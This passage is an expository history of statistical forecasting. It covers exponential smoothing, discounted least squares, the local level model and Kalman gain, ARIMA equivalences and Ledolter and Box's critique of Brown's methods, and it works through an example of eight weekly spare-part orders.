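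The constant-gain rule is also an exact solution, though to a slightly different problem. Suppose we add a penalty for moving away from the starting value, β^T × w × (a − ℓ_0)², to S(a). The minimum becomes

(N_T + β^T w ℓ_0) / (D_T + β^T w)

If w = 1/(1 − β), the denominator is 1/(1 − β) in every period, and the gain is 1 − β from the beginning. Simple exponential smoothing therefore gives its starting value the weight of 1/(1 − β) observations made in period zero. That is 2.5 observations when β = 0.6 and ten when β = 0.9, which is a lot of weight for a starting value that is only a guess, as it may be for a new product.

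Control engineers still use discounted least squares, but to estimate many coefficients instead of one level. *Model-Free Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control for Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) fits a matrix of coefficients by minimising discounted squared errors plus a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The same discount factor applies to the penalty at every step, so its effect fades as data accumulate.

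Software offers both versions of the average, and they are easy to confuse. In the Python library pandas, the default setting divides by the sum of the weights, which is exact DLS, and changing the "adjust" option gives the recursion started at the first observation. With α = 0.4, the two settings return 117.61 and 117.32 for the eight orders. Zehna and Bessler had arrived at the exact version in 1966 and called it "finite exponential smoothing". They were applying smoothing to an inventory model with a recursion that started from zero, so its weights, as in Brown's early papers, did not add up to 1.

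The criterion also gives a way to handle missing data. If nobody recorded the orders for week nine, its term drops out of the sum, but the older terms still age. N and D both shrink by the factor β, so their ratio stays the same, and the gain in week ten is 0.53 instead of 0.40. The level has had an extra week to change, so the next observation deserves more weight. Gardner describes formulas of this kind that Wright published in 1986, and Aldrin and Damsleth's complaint that they were ad hoc. Aldrin and Damsleth built an elaborate alternative, but it gave about the same results on the two series they tried. A similar adjustment handles a single figure that covers k periods. The forecaster divides the figure by k and replaces α with 1 − (1 − α)^k, so two weeks' orders reported together get a gain of 0.64 instead of 0.40.

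### When the discount factor reaches 1

With β = 1 every error counts equally, and the DLS criterion is the OLS criterion. The exact gain, (1 − β)/(1 − β^T), simplifies to 1/(1 + β + … + β^(T−1)), which is 1/T at β = 1. The recursion is then the running update of the plain average.

The constant gain, 1 − β, becomes zero, and the level never moves from its starting value. The forecasts for week nine show how far apart the two rules drift:

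| β | Exact gain in week 8 | Exact DLS forecast | Constant gain | Forecast of recursion started at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 119 | 1 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 0.407 | 117.6 | 0.4 | 117.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.176 | 112.3 | 0.1 | 107.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.129 | 110.6 | 0.01 | 100.8 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 110.4 | 0 | 100 |

Simple exponential smoothing therefore cannot reproduce OLS with any fixed α. Its weights on the observations, α(1 − α)^j, are equal only when α = 0, which makes them all zero. With β = 0.99 and eight observations, the exact discounted least squares estimate is close to the plain average, while the recursion's estimate is still within one order of its initial guess.

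### Why the errors are squared

The saving in storage depends on the squares. Expanding S(a) gives

S(a) = D_T a² − 2N_T a + Q_T

where Q_T is the discounted sum of the squared observations, which updates in the same way as the other two. Three numbers describe the whole curve however long the history, and the location of its lowest point needs only N and D.

Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, kept the discounting and varied the measure of error. Any quadratic measure, including those for regressions with several predictors, has a fixed-size recursion like the one above, but other measures generally do not. If the forecaster minimises discounted absolute errors, for instance, the solution is a weighted median. The total discounted error then has a corner at every past observation, and finding its minimum requires all of them. Luxenberg and Boyd calculate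 that the computing time for a whole series therefore grows at least with the square of its length. To avoid this, they keep a fixed window of recent data and approximate the older errors with a quadratic.

A median would have suited the orders quite well. With β = 0.6, the discounted median of the eight weeks is 119, compared with a discounted mean of 117.6, because the four weeks before the jump have too little weight to lower the median. Gardner reports that Cipra developed smoothing on this basis in 1992, but squared errors remain the usual choice.

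### Fitting a straight line or a curve

A constant poorly describes sales that grow every month. In 1961, Brown and Meyer extended the method to polynomials of any degree. They smoothed the series, smoothed the result with the same α, and so on. According to their "fundamental theorem", the least-squares coefficients of a polynomial of degree n are simple combinations of the first n + 1 smoothed series. A line needs two passes and a quadratic three, so the file holds two or three numbers per product instead of its full sales history.

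In the same issue of *Operations Research*, D'Esopo showed in a two-page note that the estimates minimise the discounted sum of squares, as Zehna later acknowledged. Dobbie (1963) stated the result most simply in a three-page letter, *A Simple Proof of a Theorem in Exponential Smoothing*. A polynomial of degree n or less minimises the discounted sum of squares if and only if smoothing it once, twice, and up to n + 1 times gives the same values as smoothing the data that many times. Dobbie worked at Arthur D. Little, as did Brown and Meyer.

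The straight line shows why this holds. Let the line have the value a now and rise by b each period, so that its value j periods ago was a − bj, and let r_j be the error of the observation at that age. Assume a long history. Setting the derivatives of the discounted sum of squares with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions:

Σ β^j r_j = 0

Σ j β^j r_j = 0

Smoothing the errors once gives α Σ β^j r_j. Smoothing them twice gives α² Σ (j + 1) β^j r_j, because there are j + 1 ways to split a delay of j periods between two passes. Both smoothed values are zero exactly when both conditions hold. Smoothing is a weighted sum, so when the smoothed errors are zero, the smoothed data equal the smoothed line. In general, the weights in pass i are β^j times a polynomial in j of degree i − 1, so n + 1 passes supply all n + 1 conditions for fitting a polynomial of degree n.

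Matching the smoothed line to the smoothed data, ℓ and ℓ′, gives a = 2ℓ − ℓ′ and b = (ℓ − ℓ′) × α/β, the double-smoothing formulas that Brown obtained by correcting for the lag. By the theorem, these formulas also give the discounted least-squares line. AIxCape's software documentation page *Brown's Double Exponential Smoothing* gives the forecast h periods ahead as a + h·b.

On the eight orders, with α = 0.4 and both smoothed series starting at 100, ℓ is 117.32 and ℓ′ is 113.41. The line has a current value of 121.2 and a slope of 2.6, so the forecasts are 123.8 for week nine and 131.7 for week twelve. Orders have stayed between 118 and 122 for four weeks, so 131.7 looks wrong. The forecast is too high because the method fitted a slope to a jump in orders. DLS finds the best line for a given discount factor, but it does not test whether a line is the right model.

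Brown's double smoothing has only one constant, while Holt's method for trends has separate constants for the level and the slope. Gardner shows that double smoothing is a special case of Holt's method, in which the level changes by α(2 − α) of each error and the slope by α². With α = 0.4, these fractions are 0.64 and 0.16. *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting* found that, under its assumed model and with the constants inside their usual limits, the standard error of one-step forecasts was at most 1.6% higher with double smoothing than with Holt's method, even with unlimited data for choosing the constants. This loss of accuracy is small for a stock system with thousands of products, but the result holds only if sales behave as the model assumes.

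Zehna's complaint about formulas that hold only in the long run applied to the fundamental theorem too. He worked out what happens with a finite history when both smoothed series start from the first observation of a rising line. After t further periods, the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by

1 − β^t − α t β^t

With α = 0.1 and t = 12, this factor is 0.38. If a product's sales grow by 10 a month, the estimated slope after a year would be 3.8, and the estimate of the current level would be about 30 too low. With α = 0.4 and the same t, the factor is 0.99. Fitting the line by exact DLS, with the sums computed over the actual history, removes this bias but needs more storage. The bias disappears because weighted least squares recovers a straight line from any two or more points on it.

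Brown's 1963 book went beyond polynomials to exponential curves and to sine waves for seasonal patterns, all fitted by discounted least squares. This general version needs more arithmetic, but *An Analysis of General Exponential Smoothing* derived a system of equations that gives the same forecasts with less. The storage is still modest. *On the nature of the stock market*, a thesis whose author worked out the technique independently, gives the requirement as M² + M + 2 numbers for a curve with M parameters, or eight for a straight line, whatever the length of the series. The thesis remarks that such a simple idea must already exist in the literature.

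### Smoothing as kernel regression

Statisticians later derived the same formula a second way, from kernel regression. This method estimates a curve at a chosen point by averaging the observations near it, with weights that decline with distance. The kernel function sets the shape of the decline, and the bandwidth, h, sets its speed. Gijbels, Pope and Wand (1999) showed in *Understanding exponential smoothing via kernel regression* that exponential smoothing fits this framework. Richardson (2003) sets out the steps in *Exponential Smoothing of Time Series and Kernel Regression*.

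The exact DLS level is a kernel-weighted average of the observations. The kernel is K(u) = e^u for u ≤ 0 and zero for u > 0, and the forecast for period T + 1 gives the observation from period t the weight K((t − T − 1)/h). If the bandwidth h is −1/ln β, this weight equals β^(T+1−t). Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights cancels one factor of β and leaves N_T/D_T. A discount factor of 0.6 corresponds to a bandwidth of about two periods, and 0.9 to about nine and a half.

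This reading justifies the common practice of trying several values of β and keeping the one with the smallest squared one-step errors. The usual way to choose a bandwidth in kernel regression is cross-validation, which estimates each observation from all the others and picks the bandwidth with the smallest average squared error. A one-sided kernel gives later observations no weight, so the estimate of each observation uses only earlier ones. That estimate is the one-step forecast, so the two procedures are the same.

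Kernel theory also explains why smoothing lags behind a trend. A forecast is an estimate at the edge of the data, where all the observations lie on one side and a locally fitted constant performs worst. The bias of a local constant there is roughly proportional to the bandwidth, while that of a locally fitted line is proportional to the bandwidth squared. Double smoothing reduces the bias by fitting a line near the edge. If observations come from a smooth curve plus noise, the best bandwidth for a local constant, measured as a fraction of the whole time span, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). Someone who records the same span eight times as often should therefore average over about four times as many observations.

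When successive errors are positively correlated, minimising one-step prediction errors selects a shorter bandwidth than would be best for estimating the underlying curve. Richardson argues that this is appropriate for prediction, because a positive error last period makes another one likely, so the latest observations carry extra information. When the errors are negatively correlated, the selected bandwidth is longer. This analysis assumes a smooth curve, so it helps little with a series like the orders, whose level jumps.

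### A criterion without a probability model

Zehna's deeper objection was to the criterion itself. Ordinary least squares has a statistical justification. If the observations are a constant plus independent noise of equal variance, the plain average has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted average, and discounting only throws information away. Zehna wrote that adopting the discounted criterion was "tantamount to selecting an estimate by fiat". The criterion defines a best estimate without any account of how the data arise, so it gives no grounds for expecting the forecasts to be accurate or for judging how large their errors are likely to be.

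The criterion also does not supply the discount factor. S(a) has a minimum for every β. Minimizing S(a) over β as well does not work, because at β = 0 only the latest error counts and the minimum is zero. Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, pointed out that Brown recommended a β between 0.7 and 0.9, a range for which they found neither empirical support nor a theoretical reason. The range does badly on the eight orders. With the recursion started at 100, the sum of squared one-step errors is 1,163 for β = 0.9 and 705 for β = 0.7, and it is smallest, at 418, for a β of about 0.09. Seven errors dominated by one jump are far too few to judge the range, but they show how much forecast accuracy can depend on β, which the method takes as given.

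Ledolter and Box also criticised Brown for choosing the curve by eye. Brown had judged that short stretches of IBM's daily closing share prices resembled quadratic curves, and fitted a quadratic with β = 0.9. Ledolter and Box compared this with a model chosen using statistical tests on the same data. That model was so close to a random walk that its forecast was almost the same as the latest price.

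| Days ahead | Mean squared error, discounted quadratic | Mean squared error, near-random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186.8 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 279.8 | 188.0 |
| 3 | 378.2 | 291.3 |

The quadratic's squared error was twice as large one day ahead. Its successive one-step errors had a correlation of 0.71, so each day's error could have helped to predict the next, but the method did not use it. Tuning can hardly explain the gap, since the winning forecast was almost the naive one. But the example counts against the quadratic and the assumed β more than against discounting, because a discounted constant with β near zero would have given nearly the same forecasts as the winner. They declined to test another of Brown's examples, the sales of the Warmdot filter, because the series appeared to be artificial, produced from the model that Brown had fitted to it.

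The part of the objection that concerns β is easily answered by estimating β from past one-step errors. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give a more formal version of this answer. They replace the squared error with the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable an observation is under a given distribution, and discount it in the same way. For normally distributed data with a known variance, this gives the smoothed level again. The same is true for counts, because the discounted log-likelihood of a Poisson distribution with mean μ is N_T ln μ − D_T μ, apart from terms without μ, and it is largest at the smoothed level, μ = N_T/D_T. They write of the distribution used in the discounted criterion, "At no point do we regard this frame as true." They then choose β by maximising the likelihood of the one-step predictions.

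Using a likelihood in this way still does not make the exact DLS gain optimal for a particular process. Donker van Heel and Shephard compared it with the gain of the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that calculates the best weight for each new observation under a specified model. Their model was the local level model, in which the level follows a random walk and each observation adds independent noise. If the level's steps have 0.267 times the variance of the noise, the filter's gain settles at 0.4, the same as DLS with β = 0.6. With no prior knowledge of the level, both gains also start at 1. In between they differ:

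| Week | Exact DLS gain, β = 0.6 | Kalman gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 0.434 | 0.406 |

If the model is right, exact discounted least squares gives slightly too much weight to each new observation in the early weeks. The discrepancy lasts longest when the level moves very little relative to the noise.

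## When ordinary least squares fails, and when smoothing is optimal, 1960 to 1976

In 1960, six years before Zehna objected to the discounted criterion, John Muth found a kind of series for which the smoothed level has the smallest expected error of any estimate. His analysis provides one answer to Zehna's objection and also explains why the plain average of the eight spare-part orders, 110.4, was such a poor forecast.

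### What the plain average assumes

Ordinary least squares gives the best estimate of a level if the level never moves and the errors around it are uncorrelated and have equal variance, σ². The proof is short. A weighted average of n observations is unbiased if its weights, w_1 to w_n, add up to 1, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights add up to 1,

Σ w_t² = 1/n + Σ (w_t − 1/n)²

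which is smallest when every weight is 1/n. The variance of the plain average is then σ²/n, so every extra observation helps.

Suppose instead that a clerk guessed the orders in four of the eight weeks, and the guesses have four times the error variance of the proper counts. The plain average is still unbiased, but its variance is 0.31 times that of a proper count. Weighting each week by the inverse of its variance lowers this to 0.20. These weights favour recent weeks only if the clerk's records have improved over time.

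Correlated errors cause a different problem. Suppose errors one week apart have a correlation of 0.5, those two weeks apart 0.25, and so on. Then 100 weekly observations estimate the level only about as precisely as 34 independent ones. Equal weights are still close to the best for estimating a fixed level, but using the average as next week's forecast ignores the half of this week's error that is expected to persist. Allowing for it reduces the expected squared error of the forecast by a quarter.

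Ordinary least squares does worst when the level of a series moves, because it averages all past observations and a forecaster needs the current level. A statistics textbook from Macmillan illustrates this with 96 years of lake levels. The 15-year moving average lags whenever the lake changes direction, while the three-year average follows the larger rises and falls.

### Muth's permanent and transitory changes

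The economist Milton Friedman had proposed that consumers forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of past income. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, he justified the rule informally, as a plausible way to use the past. In *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts* (1960), Muth worked backwards from the rule to a series for which it would be the best forecast.

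That series has two kinds of random change. A transitory change, such as a one-off bonus, lasts a single period, while a permanent change, such as a promotion, affects every later period too. Statisticians now call this the local level model, or a random walk plus noise:

y_t = μ_t + ε_t

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + η_t

Here μ_t is the unobserved true level, ε_t is the noise, with variance σ², and η_t is the step in the level, with variance qσ². The noise terms and the steps are all independent of one another. The signal-to-noise ratio, q, measures how much the level moves compared with the noise. For the spare part, a new customer who orders every week changes μ, while a customer who happens to order twice in one week changes only ε.

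Koopman (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Local Level Model* that the model includes series suited to the plain average, when the steps have no variance, and series suited to the naive forecast, when the noise has no variance.

Future steps are as likely to be up as down, so the best estimate of today's level is the best forecast for both next week and next year. This justifies the flat line of forecasts that simple exponential smoothing produces. Muth also warned that the estimate of the permanent part is imperfect, so an economist who relates consumption to estimated permanent income will get a slightly biased coefficient.

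Muth may not have been the first to reach the result. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, traced it to Wold's doctoral thesis of 1938. Wold had studied series in which each value is correlated with only a limited number of neighbours. The period-to-period changes in Muth's series are of this kind, since each is correlated only with the changes just before and after it. Applying Wold's results to them gives Muth's formula in a few lines. But Lang admits that readers looking for the formula in the thesis will probably be disappointed, because Wold developed the result piecemeal over two chapters.

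### Why more data can make the average worse

To see how well a plain average works when the level moves as in Muth's model, we estimate the current level by the mean of the last n observations. We measure variances in units of the noise variance, so the noise has variance 1 and each step in the level has variance q.

The noise contributes 1/n to the variance of the estimation error, as before. The steps contribute the rest. Only the newest observation includes the most recent step, so the mean misses (n − 1)/n of it. The mean also misses (n − 2)/n of the step before that, and so on back to the oldest observation. The steps are independent, so their variances add:

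q × [(n − 1)² + (n − 2)² + … + 1²] / n² = q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The total error variance of the n-period mean is therefore

1/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

With q = 0.1 the two parts are:

| n | From the noise | From the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.29 |

The total error variance is lowest at n = 6. Each observation beyond that increases it, by about q/3 when n is large. With 100 observations, the plain average has more than three times the error variance of the latest observation alone.

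The usual standard error of a mean, the standard deviation of the data divided by √n, understates the actual error. For 100 observations with q = 0.1, the standard error is typically about 0.16 noise standard deviations, while the actual error is typically about 1.8, eleven times as large.

A q of 0.1 is realistic for some series, such as Koopman's example of the yearly flow of the Nile from the 1870s to 1970. In the slides' plot of the weights, the latest year gets a little over a quarter of the total, which corresponds to a q of about 0.1. But some levels move so slowly that averaging over a long period does no harm. The best window for an equal-weighted average is roughly √(3/q) observations, or about a year of weekly data when q is 0.001.

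### The best smoothing constant

Smoothing corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the error, so the task is to find the best fraction. Suppose that, just before a new observation arrives, the estimate of the level has error variance P. Moving it the fraction α towards the observation leaves 1 − α of the old error and adds α of the new noise. The error variance becomes

(1 − α)²P + α²

The derivative with respect to α is zero at

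α = P/(P + 1)

When the old estimate is uncertain, P is large and the correction should be large too. Substituting this α into the variance gives P/(P + 1) again, so the remaining error variance, in units of the noise variance, equals the gain α.

Before the next observation the level takes another step, which adds q to the variance, so the new P is α + q. For the local level model, the Kalman filter consists of repeating these two calculations. With q = 0.1 and no prior knowledge of the level, the gain is 1 in the first week, 0.52 in the second, 0.38 in the third and 0.274 in the eighth. It settles when each round returns the same value, that is, when

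α = (α + q)/(α + q + 1)

This rearranges to α² + qα − q = 0, and the positive solution is

α = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

For q = 0.1 this gives α = 0.27, and the error variance is also 0.27. From this point on, the filter is simple exponential smoothing with a fixed α. QuantEcon applies the filter to a series whose noise has five times the standard deviation of its steps, so q = 0.04 and the best α is 0.18.

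The table compares smoothing at the best α with equal-weighted averages:

| q | Best α, and its error variance | Best window for a mean | Error variance of that mean | Error variance of a 50-period mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 17 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 6 | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.75 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.00 | 162 |

A moving average with a well-chosen window does fairly well. At q = 0.1 its error variance is 18% higher than that of smoothing. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) studies Bollinger Bands, the lines that share traders draw around a moving average of the price, and treats the rolling mean as an approximation to the local level model with a matching q. A moving average with a badly chosen window does much worse, and the plain average of a long history amounts to a very long window.

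The choice of α matters less than it may seem from the table. With q = 0.1, smoothing has an error variance of 0.289 at α = 0.2 and 0.306 at α = 0.4. The next observation also includes that week's step and noise, which add 1.1 to each figure. The expected squared forecast error is then 1.37 at the best α, 1.39 at 0.2 and 1.41 at 0.4. It rises more when α is far too low, reaching 1.58 at α = 0.1. Winters also found that the error changed little near the best weights for his sales series.

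The model also gives the error estimate that Zehna found lacking in discounted least squares. The expected squared error of a forecast h periods ahead is (1 + α + hq) times the noise variance. With q = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.37 for next week and 2.47 for twelve weeks ahead. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) describes a choice between the simplicity of smoothing and the uncertainty estimates of the Kalman filter. When observations arrive at regular intervals, the two calculations converge, so a forecaster who knows q and the noise variance can use simple smoothing and still estimate the uncertainty of the forecasts.

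### When the level stays put

The plain average is more accurate than exponential smoothing when the level is fixed. With q = 0 the formula gives a long-run gain of zero, and the filter's gain in period n is 1/n, which is the running update of the plain average. The average's error variance falls to 0.01 after 100 observations and keeps falling. With a fixed α, the error variance of smoothing levels off at α/(2 − α). For α = 0.2 that is 0.11, the same as for a nine-period mean, even after a thousand observations.

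The effect on forecasts is modest. After 100 weeks the expected squared error for the next observation is 1.01 with the plain average and 1.11 with smoothing, a difference of 10%. The opposite mistake is much worse. If q is 0.1 and the forecaster averages 100 weeks, the expected squared error is 4.39, more than three times the 1.37 that smoothing achieves. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the level moves therefore has good reason to smooth.

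The spare-part orders fit neither description, since their level was constant except for one jump after four weeks. If the date of the jump is known, the best forecast is a weighted average of the means before and after it. With four observations on each side, the best weight on the earlier mean is 0.25/(0.5 + δ²), where δ is the size of the jump in noise standard deviations. This weight is a third for a jump of half a standard deviation and a sixth for a jump of one. The jump in the orders was about 8.6 standard deviations, so the weight is about 0.3% and the forecast is the later mean, 119.7.

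Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, developed this idea into a weighted least-squares method for regressions whose coefficients jump. It uses every observation but weights each interval between breaks differently, which lowered the mean squared forecast error. Pesaran and Timmermann had earlier chosen how far back before the last break to start the data. Both methods require an estimate of when the breaks happened. Smoothing does not, but it produces several poor forecasts after each break.

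### Old observations as readings of today's level

Generalised least squares (GLS) explains why the weights on old observations decline geometrically in Muth's model. It extends OLS to errors that have unequal variances or are correlated, by weighting the data according to the inverse of the errors' covariance matrix.

We can treat each past observation as a reading of today's level. An observation j periods old equals today's level, minus the j steps the level has taken since, plus its own noise, so its error variance, 1 + jq, grows with age. The errors are also correlated. Neither orders from ten weeks ago nor those from eleven weeks ago include the ten latest steps, so if one is far below today's level, the other probably is too. The covariance of two errors is q times the smaller of the two ages. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) gives the corresponding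 result counted forwards from the start of the series, where the levels at two dates share every step up to the earlier date.

Correcting only for the unequal variances would give an observation of age j a weight proportional to 1/(1 + jq). With q = 0.1, a 20-week-old observation would get a third of the weight of the newest one, whereas GLS gives it about 0.2%. The difference comes from the correlation. Old observations have largely the same errors, so averaging many of them doesn't cancel the errors.

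The exact weights follow from one condition. If w_j is the weight on age j, the weighted sum of the covariances with observation j must be the same for every j. Otherwise, shifting some weight from one observation to another would lower the variance of the estimate. Writing out the condition for ages j and j + 1 and subtracting gives

w_j − w_(j+1) = q × (w_(j+1) + w_(j+2) + …)

The weight drops from one age to the next by q times the total weight on everything older. The exponential smoothing weights are w_j = αβ^j, with β = 1 − α. They drop by α²β^j from age j to age j + 1, and the weights older than j add up to β^(j+1), so the condition holds if α² = q(1 − α), which is the equation for the best gain. With a long history, exponential smoothing with this gain is therefore the GLS estimate of the current level.

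Discounted least squares gives the same weights under different assumptions about the errors. A forecaster would multiply squared errors by β^j if the errors were independent and their variance grew exponentially with age. In the local level model the variance grows only linearly, but the errors are correlated, and in the long run both descriptions lead to the same estimate. The estimates differ only early on, when there is a gap between the exact discounted gain and the Kalman gain, which Donker van Heel and Shephard measured.

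For the eight orders, GLS with q = 0.1 gives weights that fall from 0.274 on the newest week to 0.052 on the oldest, and a forecast of 114.8. This is better than 110.4 but still too low, because q = 0.1 implies a level that would hardly ever jump by 18 units when the noise is about 2.

Applying GLS directly takes a lot of computing. Lopes (2026), in slides on the model, writes the whole series as a single normal vector whose covariance matrix has one row and one column for each observation. The estimate involves the inverse of that matrix, and Lopes uses an algebraic identity to reduce the work. The Kalman filter avoids the matrix by carrying forward only the latest estimate and its variance.

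### The ARIMA model with the same forecasts

Box and Jenkins, in their 1970 book, forecast a series by taking differences of it until it is stable and then describing the result by its own past values and past errors. Their ARIMA(0,1,1) model uses no past values, one round of differencing and one past error. Its link with smoothing takes two lines. Since y_t = ℓ_(t−1) + e_t and the level changes by αe_(t−1) between one forecast and the next,

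y_t − y_(t−1) = e_t − (1 − α)e_(t−1)

This is the ARIMA(0,1,1) equation. It holds for any list of numbers, because it only rearranges the smoothing recursion. In the orders smoothed with α = 0.4, the errors in weeks five and six were 19.10 and 9.46. The equation gives a change of 9.46 − 0.6 × 19.10 = −2, and orders did fall by 2 between those weeks.

The equation becomes a model if we assume that the errors e_t are uncorrelated and have constant variance. Smoothing with that α then has the smallest expected squared error, because the past cannot help predict the next error. The assumption is false for the orders, where the four errors after the jump are all positive. A forecaster can apply the smoothing rule to any series, but only a series with uncorrelated errors follows the model.

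In the local level model, each change y_t − y_(t−1) is a step plus the difference between two noises. Koopman shows that successive changes have a correlation of −1/(q + 2) and that changes further apart are uncorrelated. The correlation is negative because a change caused by noise, unlike one caused by a step, tends to reverse in the next period. In the ARIMA equation, the correlation between successive changes is −β/(1 + β²). Setting the two equal gives (1 − β)² = qβ, the same equation for the best gain as before.

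The two models therefore give the same forecasts, but they allow different values of α. In the local level model, the correlation between successive changes must lie between −½ and 0, so α is between 0 and 1. The ARIMA equation also works for α between 1 and 2. With α = 1.2, the weights are 1.2, −0.24, 0.048 and so on, alternating in sign. In such series, a rise tends to be followed by another, which independent noise around a random walk cannot produce. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026), which smooths a measure of radiation dose from one treatment session to the next, keeps α at 1 or below so that the level is still an average.

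The correlation gives a quick estimate of α. The seven weekly changes in the orders are 4, −6, 4, 18, −2, 4 and −3. If their true mean is zero, as the local level model assumes, the correlation between successive changes is about −0.08. This implies a q of 11 and an α of 0.92, close to the value of about 0.91 that minimized the squared one-step errors in the previous section. Both estimates depend almost entirely on the jump of 18, and seven changes are too few to establish that the orders follow the model.

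### Ledolter and Box on Brown's methods

Muth had identified the series that suits simple smoothing. Ledolter and Box did the same for all of Brown's methods in their 1976 paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proving that each method gives the smallest mean squared error if and only if the series follows one particular ARIMA model.

The theorem has a simple recipe. The curve determines which combination of current and past observations appears on the left side of the equation. The right side is the same combination of errors, except that an error j periods old has its coefficient multiplied by β^j:

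| Curve fitted | Series for which the method is optimal |
|---|---|
| Constant | y_t − y_(t−1) = e_t − βe_(t−1) |
| Straight line | y_t − 2y_(t−1) + y_(t−2) = e_t − 2βe_(t−1) + β²e_(t−2) |
| 12-month sine wave around zero | y_t − √3 y_(t−1) + y_(t−2) = e_t − √3 βe_(t−1) + β²e_(t−2) |

A forecaster who uses one of these methods makes the corresponding assumption, usually without knowing it. For the straight line, a general ARIMA model has two free coefficients on past errors, while Brown's method sets both from a single β. Ledolter and Box found no reason why series in business or engineering should obey such restrictions more often than others.

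Two years earlier, *Exponential Smoothing as a Special Case of a Linear Stochastic System*, an article in *Operations Research*, had offered an explanation for why smoothing predicts many business, economic and quality-control series well. It derived smoothing as the limit of a physical type of system, in which a first-order process feeds back on itself. Its examples were IBM's share price and measurements from an automatic screw machine. A 1973 thesis by Pandit had drawn a similar comparison with a spring and a damper. Ledolter and Box called the analogy strange and wrote that many series modelled by the Box–Jenkins method contradicted it.

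They also argued that the theorem makes Brown's calculations unnecessary. For a straight line, the next forecast is 2y_T − y_(T−1) − 2βe_T + β²e_(T−1), with no coefficients to update. In their tests, the two methods gave the same forecasts apart from rounding.

The theorem is less damaging to simple smoothing than to the rest of Brown's system. The ARIMA(0,1,1) model has only one free coefficient on past errors, so a forecaster who estimates β from the data can choose any value the model allows between 0 and 1. The forecaster still has to assume that one round of differencing is enough. The theorem also concerns only which method is best, and the figures for α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 show that a slightly wrong method can lose very little accuracy.

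Ledolter and Box also objected to automatic forecasting as such, because "it discourages the use of the human mind". They had in mind a statistician who examines each series, proposes a model, estimates it and checks the errors. This was practical for a single share price but not for a wholesaler with thousands of slow-selling items.

### Trends, seasons and levels that return

Neither a constant mean nor simple smoothing suits a series that grows steadily. If orders rise by 10 a week for 100 weeks, the plain average is 505 below the next week's value, and the gap widens by 5 every week. The lag of smoothing stays constant, and a larger α reduces it but makes the forecasts noisier. For a series that rises by half a noise standard deviation per period, the best α is about 0.75, and the expected squared error of the next forecast is 2.04 times the noise variance, compared with close to 1 for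 a straight line fitted to a long history. A best-fitting α near 1 can therefore indicate an unmodelled trend instead of a level that moves a great deal.

Economists and statisticians soon extended Muth's argument to trends. *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting* proposed a probability model for smoothing with a trend and chose the weights that minimised the mean squared error. Its companion article, *On the Optimality of Adaptive Forecasting*, showed that the model's series becomes stationary after being differenced twice, and that the forecasts are the best linear ones. In modern terms, the slope, like the level, follows a random walk. Koopman's slides identify this local linear trend model with ARIMA(0,2,2) and with Holt's method. If the slope never changes, the earlier argument applies again, and an ordinary least-squares line is better than any discounted one.

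Seasonal series cause a different failure. Suppose monthly sales swing 20 units above and below a constant level in a smooth yearly wave. An average over whole years gets the level right but misses individual months by up to 20. One month ahead, smoothing with α = 0.2 misses by up to 20.5, because the smoothed level follows the season with a lag. With α = 0.4 the largest miss is 18. The naive forecast misses by up to 10 one month ahead but by up to 40 six months ahead. The Macmillan textbook recommends averaging over a full cycle, which removes the season from the level but doesn't forecast it. To forecast the season, the forecaster must either adjust the data for it first or add seasonal terms to the model. McKenzie found that the main seasonal systems of the time, including Brown's and Holt-Winters, were each optimal only for a particular family of series.

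Muth's level has no long-run mean to return to, so the range of values it might reach keeps widening. An unemployment rate or a river's flow may instead drift back towards a long-run mean. A flat forecast at the latest level is then too high after a run of high values. Donker van Heel and Shephard allow for this by mixing the long-run mean into the discounted estimate. This moves each forecast part of the way back to the mean, unless the data have all of the weight, in which case the method reduces to ordinary discounting.

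## Forecasting competitions make smoothing a benchmark, 1979 to 2003

Ledolter and Box had proved that each smoothing method is optimal for only one ARIMA model. Most statisticians of the 1970s therefore concluded that a forecaster who picks a model from the whole ARIMA family and checks its errors should do at least as well as one who applies the same rule to every series. Gardner recalls that even in 1985 many thought smoothing should be disregarded, because they saw it as either a special case of ARIMA or an ad hoc procedure. Newbold and Granger's 1974 comparison of several methods on 106 economic series gave these statisticians some support, since the Box–Jenkins approach did best.

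### The 1979 study and its critics

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, tested a range of methods on 111 series and found the simple ones more accurate than the ARIMA models. They also tried to reconcile three earlier studies with conflicting conclusions, and used regressions to relate accuracy to the characteristics of each series. According to Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), simple methods were also more accurate than ARIMA models in the next two competitions.

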